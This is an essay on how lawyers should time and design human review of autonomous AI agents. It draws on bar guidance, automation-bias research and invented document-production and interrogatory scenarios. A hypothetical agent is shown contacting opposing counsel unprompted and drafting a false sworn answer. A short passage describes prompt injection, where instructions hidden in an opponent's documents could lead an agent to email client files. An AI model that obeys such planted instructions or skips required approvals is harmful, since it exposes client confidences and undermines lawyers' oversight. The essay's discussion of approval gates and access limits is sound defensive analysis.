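*Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy* (Murray, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Murray, a law professor, argues that generative AI mainly affects the tasks of legal practice, while agentic AI affects "professional autonomy and judgment." Murray thinks this doesn't require new rules if lawyers apply the existing principles carefully.

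Review that keeps decisions with the lawyer has to happen at a different time than review that catches mistakes. Reading the demand letter before it goes out is enough to catch a wrong name or a false statement. But to control which claim comes first, the lawyer has to choose it before the agent starts drafting, or be willing to throw the draft away.

### Judgment, accountability and skill

People who want lawyers to stay in charge of agents make three claims: that lawyers may not delegate their professional judgment, that an identifiable person has to answer for the work, and that lawyers who stop making decisions get worse at it.

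The ban on delegating judgment has the clearest support in bar guidance. California's bar writes that professional judgment "cannot be delegated to AI," and Washington's opinion contains much the same principle. A New York City Bar Association committee concluded in August that AI tools "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment," according to Law360.

The most direct source for this duty is Model Rule 2.1, which requires lawyers to exercise independent professional judgment and give candid advice. California has the same rule, but the state bar's Practical Guidance relies on the duties of competence and diligence and doesn't cite Rule 2.1. The Washington State Bar Association doesn't list it among the rules behind its AI opinion either. The omission could matter in California, because a lawyer who lets an agent choose the strategy a single time probably hasn't failed badly enough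 to breach the competence rule, and Rule 2.1 would fit that conduct better.

Responsibility alone doesn't explain why review has to come first, but a better version of the argument is that prior review makes it easier to hold a particular person to account. *agentic ai in legal settings*, from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, describes a risk of "accountability diffusion," in which an agent produces a document through a chain of decisions and nobody can tell where human judgment ended. The paper goes too far in saying that conduct rules assume lawyers make every material decision, since lawyers have always left some decisions to others. But several rules, including the one on candor, depend on what the lawyer knew, and a lawyer who has read and approved a motion can't later claim ignorance of what was in it.

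This also explains better than the argument from judgment why California requires approval even for routine filings. A change-of-address notice involves no strategy, but the court still needs a lawyer who can answer for it.

The claim about skill comes from commentators. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that habitual delegation of routine tasks "atrophies core competencies like legal reasoning." Neither California's guidance nor the proposed text of Florida's 2024 opinion includes this argument. It would also support a different remedy. A lawyer worried about losing skills could write one brief a month without AI, but that would not protect the clients whose briefs an agent wrote.

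### Lawyers already delegate a great deal

One objection is that lawyers already leave some decisions to others. A partner may ask an associate to draft a demand letter, and the associate will rank the claims before the partner sees anything. Paralegals choose which documents go into a binder. The comments on the Model Rules expressly let lawyers delegate work to paraprofessionals, provided they supervise it and remain responsible for it. So it isn't enough to object that an agent shapes strategy before the lawyer gets involved.

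In the proposed text of its 2024 opinion, the Florida Bar used the standards for nonlawyer assistants as a guide for AI, although it acknowledged that its rule defines such an assistant as "a person." A lawyer must always review an AI tool's work product, as with a paralegal's. Under an older Florida opinion, nonlawyers may conduct the first interview with a prospective client, but they must identify themselves as nonlawyers, ask only factual questions and refer legal questions to the lawyer. The bar found these limits especially useful for intake chatbots.

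The bar also drew on its opinions about staff when it banned lawyers from letting AI negotiate claims. Many of Florida's limits on AI tools would therefore also apply to paralegals. The lawyer must make certain decisions, whether a person or an AI tool is helping.

Unlike an agent, an associate has a license and professional duties. National Law Review emphasizes this difference, noting that "a human lawyer holds the license" and answers for the work. But most paralegals have no license either, and lawyers delegate to them every day. A more general difference is that a paralegal, like an associate, can lose a job over a serious lapse and can testify about what happened.

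It is also easier to find out why a person made a choice than why an agent did. A partner can ask the associate why overtime came last, and the associate might say, "I didn't know she needed the money soon." An agent will give reasons too, but they may not reflect how it produced the ranking. The Florida Bar observed that the size of these models makes it "virtually impossible to determine how a program came to a specific result." National Law Review recommends that new associates audit an agent's reasoning as rigorously as a junior colleague's memo. Such an audit could expose a bad argument but is less likely to expose a consideration the agent never wrote down.

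Some differences between an agent and a new associate favor the agent. A firm can test an agent on fifty closed cases in an afternoon and compare its choices with the lawyers', which the firm could never do with an associate. Some of what an agent lacks is just information. If the lawyer had put a note of the phone call in the file, the agent might have led with overtime.

Clients' expectations also matter. An older Florida opinion on overseas paralegals says the need for client consent depends partly on whether the client would expect the lawyer to handle the matter personally, and the Florida bar thinks this applies equally to AI. California's bar wants clients to understand who is giving them legal advice and how the substantive decisions are made. In one of Murray's examples, a lawyer has an agent negotiate a settlement without telling the client or getting informed consent, which raises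 problems under the rules on communication and the scope of representation. Consent might solve those problems, but Florida's current draft would apparently keep the agent out of the negotiation even with consent.

### Human judgment is flawed too

*Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law* (O'Grady and O'Grady, 2025) argues that lawyers' own decisions suffer from self-interest and confirmation bias (the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes), and that agents could help correct this. For example, a lawyer who is paid a share of the settlement may be too quick to recommend accepting an early offer, and an agent could point out that similar cases settled for more.

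The paper opens with an immigration lawyer with eleven years of experience who forgot to send the documents that start the fingerprinting process for an asylum applicant, and noticed too late for the hearing. It proposes an agent that reads along with the case and sends a reminder. The mistake was real, but the fix is imagined, and no agent was tested in the example. One of the paper's authors runs a legal technology company.

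This is a strong argument for letting agents advise lawyers, but not for letting agents make the decisions. The lawyer who receives the reminder still chooses what to do about it. The argument does weaken any claim that a lawyer's unassisted judgment is the safest option. A review rule that discouraged lawyers from using agents at all could leave clients with more missed deadlines.

### Whether approval counts as a decision

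All of this assumes that a lawyer who approves an agent's work has made a decision, but the lawyer may only have clicked a button. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act names this bias in Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. California's bar doesn't use the term, but it warns that generative AI can encourage trust by projecting confidence and emulating human responses.

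According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A lawyer who approves a brief with an invented case has made an error of commission, but could have caught it by looking up the case name. Missing the overtime claim because the agent left it out would be an error of omission. That is harder to prevent at a checkpoint, because the lawyer is looking at what the agent produced.

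Some of the evidence comes from medicine. A systematic review of software that advises clinicians found that incorrect advice leads to errors of commission, in which clinicians act on the wrong advice. The way the software presented its advice and the effort people put into verifying it both affected these errors. Doctors and lawyers have similar reasons to be careful, but reading a one-line drug alert is quite different from reading a 20-page motion.

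In a 2026 experiment, Shaw and Nave at Wharton tested nearly 1,400 people on puzzles whose obvious answer tends to be wrong. *The evidence underneath*, a research summary, reports that participants consulted an AI on more than half of the trials. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more, and those less inclined to analytical thinking, were the most likely to follow its answers.

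If half of the participants would have solved a puzzle alone, those figures imply that 75% solved it when the AI was right and 35% when it was wrong. An AI that is right more than 37.5% of the time would still improve accuracy overall. But a checkpoint is meant to catch the AI's errors, and when the AI was wrong, participants did worse than they would have done alone. A lawyer with a license at stake would presumably check more carefully than participants solving short puzzles.

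More reliable agents could make this problem worse, because it's hard to stay alert for mistakes that rarely happen. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one motion in 10,000, and a lawyer approves five of its motions a week, or about 250 a year. The lawyer would encounter one serious mistake every 40 years on average, and might not encounter any in an entire career.

A survey of 380 Indian law students fits this worry. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), students who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. That experience may have made them more careful, but careful students are also more likely to notice fabricated citations. The survey also relied on students' own accounts of their habits.

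### Experiments with law students

The best recent evidence on legal reasoning comes from a randomized trial by four University of Minnesota law professors, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 upper-level law students read a packet of legal sources and wrote a memo of around 750 words summarizing the law, some with AI and others without. All of them then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and finally used AI to revise their work.

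The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better. More surprisingly, those students also did better on the client's problem, when they no longer had AI. If relying on AI quickly harmed people's legal reasoning, they should have done worse. Schwarcz told Law360 in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework better.

A critic offered another explanation in an exchange on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026). Students had 75 minutes for reading and writing, and those without AI took 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 for those with it. The professors did not measure how much of that time went to reading. If the students without AI hurried through the packet, they may have done worse later because of the time limit.

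The trial covered a single short project, but the claim about losing skill concerns years of reliance, and the professors leave open what effect that might have. Some evidence supports the claim. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on AI-assisted office work in which fluent help left people feeling that they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

The revision stage is closer to what happens at a checkpoint, because students had to decide which of the AI's suggestions to accept. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Part of this could be chance, since a student whose first grade was luckily high will tend to score lower the next time, and no group revised without AI for comparison. But *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) had found a similar pattern on law school exams, where GPT-4 helped the weakest students and made the strongest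 do worse. Current models are far better than GPT-4 and would probably harm fewer good students' work. The worry for law firms is that an experienced lawyer may have good reasons for a sentence and still accept a smoother, weaker one.

An earlier trial with students at Minnesota and Michigan tested whether the choice of tool matters. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that 127 students took part. They did six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Work done with Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. A student handled the tool's output before the work was finished in every case, so having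 a person in the loop evidently didn't catch every error. Current models hallucinate differently, though, and the students were not approving an agent's actions.

### Can better-designed review help?

Defenders of checkpoints can reply that these experiments show what happens when people review AI output badly. Lawyers might do much better if they had fewer approvals to give, could see the sources and had enough time to read.

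The best support for this reply is research on making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance on the AI. In the employment case, the lawyer would write down which claim should come first before opening the agent's ranking. If the two answers differ, the lawyer has a reason to think again. This takes time, so it makes more sense for a few strategic choices than for every email.

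Showing more information doesn't always help. In the same research, explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact paragraph of a court decision makes checking easy, while three confident paragraphs on why the decision supports the client may only make the draft more persuasive.

The case for fewer approvals is mostly common sense. Approving 60 things a day at ten minutes each would take a lawyer ten hours, so the lawyer will only glance at most of them. Human factors research supports the case indirectly by showing that frequent false alarms often lead people to stop using a system's warnings. A lawyer whose agent stops 58 times a day for trivial reasons could learn to ignore the two stops that matter.

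Stanford Law School's *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (2024) proposes software that continuously monitors AI use and alerts a lawyer when something needs attention, with set rules for how to verify it. The proposal draws on self-driving cars, where a study found that sound alarms were relatively effective at getting inattentive drivers to look up. A co-author's company sells tools of this kind. An alarm can work well for a nonexistent citation or a misaddressed message, but it would be much harder to build one for a letter that leads with the wrong claim. A lawyer who gets used to alarms may also take silence to mean that everything is fine.

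The finding about explanations also suggests that checkpoints are of little use when a decision is about as hard to check as to make. A lawyer can check an agent's citations and still save time, because looking up a citation is much quicker than finding it. But judging whether a follow-up question in a deposition is the right one takes about as much thought as coming up with it, and the witness is waiting. For work like that, it makes more sense to keep agents out altogether, as Robert reports that Florida's bar has proposed, than to ask a lawyer to approve each question.

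## What "contemporaneous review" means in practice

The State Bar of California warned about relying on agents "without contemporaneous review" but did not say what the review should be contemporaneous with. If it meant review while the agent works, a lawyer has to watch whenever the agent runs. If it meant review when the work takes effect, the agent can run all night as long as it stops for review before sending anything. Writers on legal AI have suggested several ways to time a lawyer's review, generally without using the bar's phrase.

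### An overnight document production

Suppose a supplier sues a company for canceling a contract and asks for the company's documents about the cancellation. At 6 p.m. the company's lawyer gives an AI agent 10,000 documents, tells it to send the supplier's lawyers whatever they are entitled to, and goes home.

At 11 p.m. the agent emails opposing counsel to ask whether they want earlier drafts of the cancellation letter, revealing that earlier drafts exist. By 3 a.m. it has marked 9,000 documents irrelevant and withheld 100 as privileged, most of them confidential exchanges between the company and its lawyers. It emails the other 900 to opposing counsel.

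The agent has made two sorting mistakes. One of the 900 documents is a message in which a manager pasted the lawyer's advice that the company would probably lose at trial, without mentioning that it came from a lawyer. The 9,000 rejected documents include 90 relevant chat messages, which the agent missed because staff called the contract by a nickname.

Document review is one of the bar's examples of work that agents do. To compare costs, we can use invented numbers and assume that a lawyer needs 30 seconds to check a document and charges $300 an hour.

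### Approving every step as it happens

The most demanding reading requires a lawyer to approve each of the agent's decisions before it makes the next one. California's statement that lawyers remain responsible for approving all outputs and decisions gives this reading some support. Approving each decision would also catch some errors early. A lawyer who saw the agent reject the first chat message could explain the nickname, and the agent would not repeat the mistake 89 times. Thomson Reuters warns that agents can fail silently, and sometimes repeatedly, before anyone notices.

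None of the writers discussed here defends this reading in full. Thomson Reuters' *Generative AI* argues that lawyers must supervise any nonlawyer who assists them, "whether human or AI", but lawyers supervise paralegals without approving everything they do. Stephens raises step-by-step checking but rejects it as too much work.

In the example, the lawyer would spend about 83 hours, or more than two working weeks, on the 10,000 documents, at a cost of $25,000. The agent finished the job in nine hours.

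Even then, the lawyer might not catch every error. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI wears down the mental skills oversight requires. They also complain that developers tell users to "review" and "double-check" but give them almost no effective way to do so. Their argument applies to every kind of review, but it is most damaging to step-by-step approval, which depends on one person staying alert through thousands of nearly identical decisions.

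### Reviewing the finished product before using it

Lawyers can instead let the agent work undisturbed and check what it produces, which takes much less of their time. Partners often review associates' work this way, and it makes sense for a research memo, which has no effect until someone relies on it. The March 2026 draft of California's competence comment, quoted in LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), fits this approach fairly well. It required lawyers to verify any output "used in connection with representing a client", which does not include an agent's discarded notes.

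Stephens comes closest to defending it, by raising the possible agent exception described earlier, but concedes that checking the final output can miss errors in the preceding steps.

Christian Puzder of the legal technology company CaseFriend recommends a related approach, "assist and approve", in Daily Journal's *COPRAC's AI warning highlights legal industry's accountability gap*. Under this approach, "AI may assist; only a lawyer may decide." Applied strictly, the rule requires more than checking the final product, because an agent that marks 9,000 documents irrelevant has decided what the other side will not see, and quite possibly what its own side's lawyer will not see.

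In the example, the agent would hold the production until morning. The lawyer would read the 900 documents in seven and a half hours, for $2,250, and would have a good chance of spotting the pasted legal advice. The lawyer would still miss the 90 chat messages because the finished product contains no trace of them. The agent would also have sent the 11 p.m. email before the lawyer's review began. *Agentic AI Liability*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes this as a shift from "isolated output risk to broader workflow risk."

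### Approving each external or irreversible action

The agent could stop for human review before any action that reaches an outsider or can't be undone, rather than only when the work is finished. National Law Review's article on keeping a "human at the helm" recommends a strict version of this, in which no agent may email a client, opposing counsel or a court "without a human release click." The stated purpose is to keep the agent from binding the firm to representations it was never authorized to make.

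This would have stopped both the 3 a.m. production and the 11 p.m. email, which a lawyer would probably have reworded or not sent. The lawyer spends almost the same time reading as when reviewing the finished product, plus a few minutes for the first email.

The larger drawback is delay. The agent needs an answer about the drafts to finish sorting, so it has to wait for the lawyer to wake up or set the drafts aside and carry on. A firm could have the agent collect its questions and send them all at 8 a.m., but the production would take longer.

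A checkpoint based only on external and irreversible actions would still miss internal decisions that nobody revisits, such as marking the 90 chat messages irrelevant. Marking them sends nothing to anyone, and a lawyer could change the mark at any time. But nobody has a reason to look at those messages again, so the decision will probably stand.

A person can also approve an agent's work without reviewing it. Clicking "send" on an email with 900 attachments takes a second, and it protects the client only if someone has read the attachments.

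### Setting limits before the agent starts

National Law Review's article argues that a lawyer "in the loop" is always exhausted from reacting to work the agent has already done. A lawyer "at the helm" sets the agent's limits before it starts and uses its logs to confirm that it stayed within them. The article compares an agent to a construction foreman who must pour a foundation by Friday. The concrete truck can't come until Monday, so the foreman hires a new crew at a 50% premium without asking. The foreman's instructions were sound, but nobody had limited how the foreman could carry them out.

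The article, which appears to come from the legal software company Filevine, recommends that firms keep agents' "reasoning logs" and says professional-grade systems now provide them. Filevine may benefit if firms take this advice.

Unlike the other approaches, setting limits in advance can prevent errors that later review would not reveal. A lawyer who spends an hour writing instructions might ask the client what staff called the contract. With the nickname in its instructions, the agent would probably find all 90 chat messages. If the lawyer then spends another hour on the logs in the morning, the total cost is $600.

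However, a lawyer can't anticipate everything. An instruction to withhold any message to or from a lawyer would not cover legal advice that a manager pasted into a message to a colleague. If the agent may send anything within its limits, opposing counsel will have had the advice for six hours by the time the lawyer opens the log at 9 a.m. Even if they have to return it, they will know what it said.

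A lawyer's ability to monitor an agent also depends on the product. According to Above the Law's *Autonomous AI in Law Firms* (2026), a study led by MIT researchers examined dozens of widely used agent systems and found that many lacked basic monitoring, meaningful transparency and reliable stop controls. With such a system, a lawyer who notices a problem may not be able to stop the agent cleanly.

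The article doesn't in fact propose to rely on limits and logs alone. It sorts tasks into three tiers:

- Green: the agent can proceed without approval. Examples are routing new inquiries, organizing documents and basic scheduling.
- Yellow: the agent proposes and a lawyer decides. Examples are research memos, demand letters and medical chronologies, and every factual claim must link to its source.
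- Red: the agent may not act autonomously. Examples are final settlement negotiations, court appearances and decisions that could end a case.

Sorting documents for a production would presumably be yellow. The article warns that if an agent misapplies a privilege filter and wrongly excludes a key document, a judge will not accept "the algorithm made a mistake" as a defense. Because the proposal also includes a release click, it differs less from human approval than its slogan suggests.

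Two of its legal claims are too strong. It calls the duty to supervise under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 "absolute", although both rules require only reasonable efforts. It also interprets ABA Formal Opinion 512 to mean that lawyers cannot supervise a tool unless they can explain how it reached its output. That is stricter than the standard Muchman describes, which is a reasonable understanding of the tool's abilities.

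### "A system of delegated decisions"

In their November 2026 column, Meyers and Adler argue that for two years the profession has thought about AI mainly as asking a question and checking the answer. Newer systems take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. In their view, a lawyer now has to supervise "a system of delegated decisions." They think these systems, used well, can free lawyers for judgment and client advice.

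They argue that the existing framework covers the tool but not the workflow. In the document production, the agent decided what was relevant, what was privileged, whether to mention the drafts, and when to send the production. The lawyer never consciously delegated most of these decisions. A lawyer who thought of the job as "sorting documents" might have noticed only the first. Listing the decisions beforehand would show the lawyer that two of them involve contact with opposing counsel.

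This is a good argument against checking only the finished product, but it doesn't settle when a lawyer must step in. A lawyer could supervise delegated decisions by approving each one, limiting them in advance, or both. A firm that focuses on the system as a whole could also have sensible limits, well-trained staff and good logs, and still send out the pasted advice because nobody read that document.

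### Morris's case for proportionate review

Morris, the Los Angeles litigator, has made the most detailed proposal. Morris is a partner at Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani but submitted the August 2026 comment in an individual capacity. The comment supports COPRAC's June draft overall and asks for five changes. The two that directly concern review would replace the lawyer's duty to exercise judgment over "all aspects" of using technology with a duty covering its material aspects, and make the amount of review depend on the risk.

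The objection to "all aspects" is that it could cover computations no lawyer can inspect. A lawyer can read a document the agent marked irrelevant, but can't usefully check the millions of calculations behind that label.

Morris also thinks that checking only the final output may be inadequate for a high-risk autonomous workflow. An AI system can produce accurate text and still leave out a decisive record, base a recommendation on incomplete sources, use data the lawyer had no authority to disclose, or contact an outsider without meaningful approval. The lawyer would have a problem even if every sentence in the agent's 11 p.m. email were true and all 900 documents were relevant.

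Under Morris's proposed wording, review should be reasonable in the circumstances and take account of five factors:

- how material the task is;
- how much autonomy and access the technology has;
- how traceable and reliable the information is;
- whether anyone will receive, rely on or act on the result externally;
- the foreseeable consequences of an error.

The comment's explanation of these factors also lists whether an action is reversible, but the proposed rule wording omits it. The explanation recommends human approval before "irreversible actions", while the proposed text refers to lawyer approval before "other consequential actions." The omission may not matter much, because the consequences of an error would usually include whether anyone can undo it. But naming reversibility would help a lawyer decide whether an agent may delete duplicate files.

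For law firms, Morris proposes adding examples of reasonable measures to the comment on Rule 5.1. They include limits on what an agent may do, access controls, testing and monitoring, and "meaningful lawyer approval" before material external communications, filings and advice. So Morris combines limits set in advance with approval before important actions, and uses the five factors to decide how much of each a task needs.

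Morris also wants individual lawyers to be able to rely reasonably on tools and controls their firm has approved, unless there are warning signs. Managing lawyers would remain responsible for vetting vendors, configuring the systems and training people. This would answer part of Stephens's question about who supervises an agent that runs overnight. But Morris's draft rule doesn't include this protection, so a junior lawyer could not cite it even if COPRAC adopted the draft in full.

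Morris would also require a lawyer to tell the client about AI use that poses a significant risk or materially affects the work, which would restore a disclosure trigger much like the one COPRAC removed in June. The candor rule would require lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that no cited authority is fabricated, so an honest mistake after a careful check would not violate it.

Morris wrote while SB 574 was still pending, and asked COPRAC to state that using AI is not delegating the practice of law as long as the lawyer keeps independent judgment over material legal decisions and approves material work product, recommendations and actions "before they are used or taken." That statement would helpfully clarify the statute's ban on delegation, but COPRAC cannot decide what a statute means. A court might find the comment persuasive and still read the ban differently.

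The proposal's weak point is that it does not define "material". Whether a single document is relevant can be material if that document is the manager's message about losing at trial, even though it may seem immaterial among 10,000 unread documents. A lawyer can't identify the material documents without either looking through the set or trusting the agent to find them.

In practice, the lawyer can apply the factors to groups of documents. The 900 going to opposing counsel deserve a full reading because disclosure is external and hard to undo. So do the 100 that the agent withheld, since withholding them wrongly could lead to a dispute in court. For the 9,000 rejected documents, the lawyer could check a random sample of 300. If 90 of the 9,000 are relevant, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. One relevant message would be enough to reveal the nickname, which the agent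 could then use to search for the rest.

Including an hour for writing instructions, this takes just under 12 hours and costs about $3,550. Sampling is good at finding mistakes an agent makes repeatedly, but it will probably miss a single serious one. If the agent wrongly rejected only one crucial message, the sample would have a one in thirty chance of including it.

| Approach | Where the lawyer comes in | Time and cost | What it is likely to miss |
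|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | At each of 10,000 decisions | 83 hours, $25,000 | Errors that slip past a tired reviewer |
| Review the finished product | Before the production goes out | 7.5 hours, $2,250 | The 11 p.m. email; the 90 chat messages |
| Approve external or irreversible actions | Before each of the two emails | Slightly over 7.5 hours, about $2,250, plus delay | The 90 chat messages |
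| Set limits, then monitor | Before the agent starts and the next morning | 2 hours, $600 | The pasted advice, until after opposing counsel has it |
| Proportionate review | Before the start, before each email, and in a sample of rejected documents | About 12 hours, $3,550 | A single important document among the 9,000 |

### Which readings fit the bar texts

California's guidance best fits proportionate review, with some fixed minimums. The State Bar of California writes in its section on confidentiality that a lawyer's diligence and supervision "must correspond to the level of system access and autonomy." That would make little sense if every agent needed the same step-by-step approval. The bar's call for training on tools that run without real-time direction, mentioned earlier, also supports this reading.

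The minimums described earlier for court filings and for client information leaving the firm apply however reliable or familiar the agent is. The production in the example is full of client information, so the agent could not send it based on preset limits alone.

The confidentiality provision doesn't say when the human review must happen, so a defender of limits and monitoring could argue that a lawyer who reads the log at 9 a.m. has reviewed the transmission. The wording allows that reading, but it defeats the provision's purpose, because reviewing a disclosure afterwards does not keep the information confidential.

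Checking only the finished product falls short in California for a different reason. The bar expects lawyers to understand an agent before they deploy it, and a lawyer who first thinks about the agent when its work arrives has not done so. So "contemporaneous review" in California most sensibly means review early enough to change what the agent does. An agent may sort documents while the lawyer sleeps, but both of its emails to opposing counsel should wait until the lawyer has reviewed them.

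Guidance from other states supports parts of this. Oregon's bar recommends approval before a chatbot acts autonomously but accepts prompt review of its conversations afterwards, which is a proportionate approach for one type of agent. The New York State Bar Association's glossary defines "material use" and "consequential use," which suggests that the stakes matter there too, but neither term establishes when a lawyer must approve anything.

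Florida's draft resembles the red tier because it would put some tasks off limits no matter how carefully a lawyer reviews them. Robert describes a ban on work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, which could affect the production. Deciding whether a document is privileged can take considerable legal judgment, so a cautious Florida lawyer might let an agent flag potentially privileged documents but personally make the final decision.

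### Does familiarity justify lighter checking?

Proportionate review lets lawyers check some work less, and it is tempting to do so when a tool has worked well before. ABA Opinion 512 says that a tool designed for legal practice, or one doing a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less verification, particularly if the lawyer's "prior experience" provides a reasonable basis for relying on it. The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) repeats that sentence and adds that lawyers should "trust but verify."

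National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that this invites the errors that verification should prevent. Vendors constantly update their models, so last week's experience may not predict how a tool performs today. The ABA called these tools "a rapidly moving target" in the same opinion. The critique also cites a Stanford study the ABA had relied on, in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures are for products available by 2024 and probably overstate the problem now, but the point about updates doesn't depend on them.

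The objection is largely right, and arithmetic strengthens it. Suppose a lawyer has used an agent 100 times, checked every result carefully and found no errors. An agent that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record. If the lawyer only glanced at most of the results, the record is even weaker evidence, because a glance rarely catches errors.

Lawyers can't count on courts to point out what they missed, either. Conley (2025) notes that Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers, may apply to lawyers who blindly rely on invented cases but is less likely to apply to those who miss a nuanced or creative argument through careless use of AI. The 90 missing chat messages are a similar error. The lawyer might never hear about them, and would then count the production as another success for the agent.

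This doesn't rule out proportionate review, because familiarity with a tool is different from risk. Morris's five factors don't include a lawyer's past experience with a tool. The critique also concludes that lawyers must verify AI outputs "according to risk", so it disagrees with the ABA about what justifies checking less.

In another example, the ABA said that a lawyer using AI to summarize many long contracts may not need to read them all if the tool first proves accurate on a smaller set. The critique similarly objects that the smaller set may be unrepresentative and that the tool may change between the test and the real job. If the lawyer in the example had tested the agent only on emails, the agent would have passed, because the nickname appears only in chat messages.

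Under the critique, testing on a subset would be acceptable for triage or a first pass if the test is recent and uses the same tool, workflow and documents as the real job. Checking a random sample of the 9,000 documents the agent rejected that night meets those conditions better than any test run beforehand, because it measures the agent's actual work on the client's documents.

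## How a firm can build and record a review checkpoint

A firm that wants a lawyer to approve an agent's important actions has to make sure the agent can't skip the approval. Telling the agent to ask before it sends anything is a weak safeguard, because the agent may misread or ignore the instruction. It is safer not to give the agent the ability to send. The agent can write an email, but a separate program stores the mail server password and sends the email only after a lawyer approves it.

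### The steps

1. The firm lists every action the agent could take, such as opening, changing, deleting or sending a file, and decides which ones it may take alone, which need approval and which are off limits.
2. The firm removes any access the agent doesn't need.
3. The software stops the agent before each action that needs approval.
4. The lawyer sees exactly what the agent proposes to do, including the text, recipients and attachments, with links to its sources.
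5. The lawyer approves, changes or refuses the action, and the software records the decision.
6. The software releases the version the lawyer approved and no other.

The list should name actions rather than tasks, because one task can involve several actions. For example, answering the other side's questions involves opening confidential files, deciding what is privileged and sending a document to an opponent.

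In *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?* (posted by Davy, 2026), Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires ("least-privilege access") and having a reliable kill switch. To be reliable, the switch should cancel the agent's passwords and any messages waiting to go out, since closing the chat window may do neither.

Akerman (2025), another law firm, instead argues that denying an agent information or blocking certain tasks will "likely undermine its vast potential". It says agents should work without those restrictions, guided by ten "commandments" stored in the knowledge base they work from. One forbids inventing sources, and another requires the agent to disclose all its sources to the attorney.

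The drawback of restricting access is that an agent confined to one case folder can't notice that the client gave a different answer under oath in an earlier lawsuit. But Akerman calls the commandments aspirational and concedes that no current technology can guarantee that an agent will obey them. One of the commandments also limits access, by forbidding the agent to open nonpublic information unless the attorney expressly directs it to. A lawyer who wants the agent to check the earlier lawsuit can add that file for this one task.

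Access limits also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to hijack the AI system that reads it. Litigation exposes agents to this risk because they have to read documents from the other side. Akerman's first commandment is that an agent accept prompts only from the attorney, but an injection succeeds when the agent fails to follow such a rule. An agent with no permission to send email can't email the client's file to anyone, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so.

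The firm also has to decide what the agent does when nobody responds to an approval request. The safe default is to do nothing, but then a lawyer's vacation could cause a missed deadline. The software should therefore send a reminder well before the deadline and pass the request to a second approver if the first doesn't answer.

At the last step, the software can compare the document with the version the lawyer approved by using digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents. If the agent has changed even a comma since the approval, the codes won't match, and the software should require the lawyer to approve the document again. It should check the recipient and attachments for changes too.

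### Who may approve

California's guidance doesn't always call for a lawyer to do the review, so a firm could let a trained paralegal approve routine scheduling emails. A lawyer would review anything that contains legal advice, takes a position for the client or goes to a court. A second AI agent can help by flagging problems, but its approval is not human review.

A junior lawyer can handle most approvals. The firm might require a senior lawyer's approval when the sources conflict, when it is unclear whether a document is privileged, or when an answer would give up a defense. If the stakes are high, it also makes sense to involve someone who didn't write the agent's instructions, because the person who wrote them may make the same mistake as the agent.

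An associate must be able to refuse to approve an agent's action. If a partner overrides the refusal, the log should show both decisions and the reason, in case the associate later needs the protection of Rule 5.2. A solo practitioner has no partner to ask but can call a colleague outside the firm, as long as the call doesn't reveal client confidences.

### An example: answering interrogatories

Interrogatories are written questions that one side in a lawsuit sends the other, which must answer under oath. The State Bar of California's examples of AI agents' work include preparing discovery responses, such as answers to interrogatories.

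Suppose a shopper sues a supermarket company in a federal court in California after slipping in an aisle. The shopper's lawyer sends 25 interrogatories, the usual federal limit, and in number 7 asks who inspected the aisle in the hour before the fall. The company has 30 days to respond, and its California lawyer gives the job to an AI agent.

The agent finds the store's cleaning log, which lists an inspection by an employee named Ruiz at 2:10 p.m. It also finds an email in which the store manager told the company's lawyer that Ruiz was on a break at 2:10 and filled in the log afterward. The agent correctly marks the email as privileged and sets it aside. It then drafts an answer that relies only on the cleaning log and names Ruiz as the inspector.

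The answer is false. Privilege protects what the manager told the lawyer, but not the fact that nobody inspected the aisle. The company can withhold the email, but it can't swear that Ruiz inspected the aisle.

If the approval screen shows only the sources the agent relied on, the lawyer will see an answer that matches the cleaning log. The screen should also list relevant documents that the agent set aside or couldn't open. A lawyer who sees the email listed can read it, call the manager and rewrite the answer.

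| Action | Is approval needed? | Source of the duty | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening client files | Not for each file; a lawyer sets the limits beforehand | Binding confidentiality rule; advisory guidance on limiting access | Which folders, who allowed access, which files the agent opened |
| Drafting answers | Not before drafting; a lawyer reviews the draft before anyone uses it | Binding competence rule and, from January 2027, SB 574; advisory guidance on reviewing outputs | Draft version, sources, the lawyer's changes |
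| Screening for privilege | A lawyer decides on flagged documents and samples the rest | Binding confidentiality and competence rules; the sampling is a precaution | Document number, decision, who made it |
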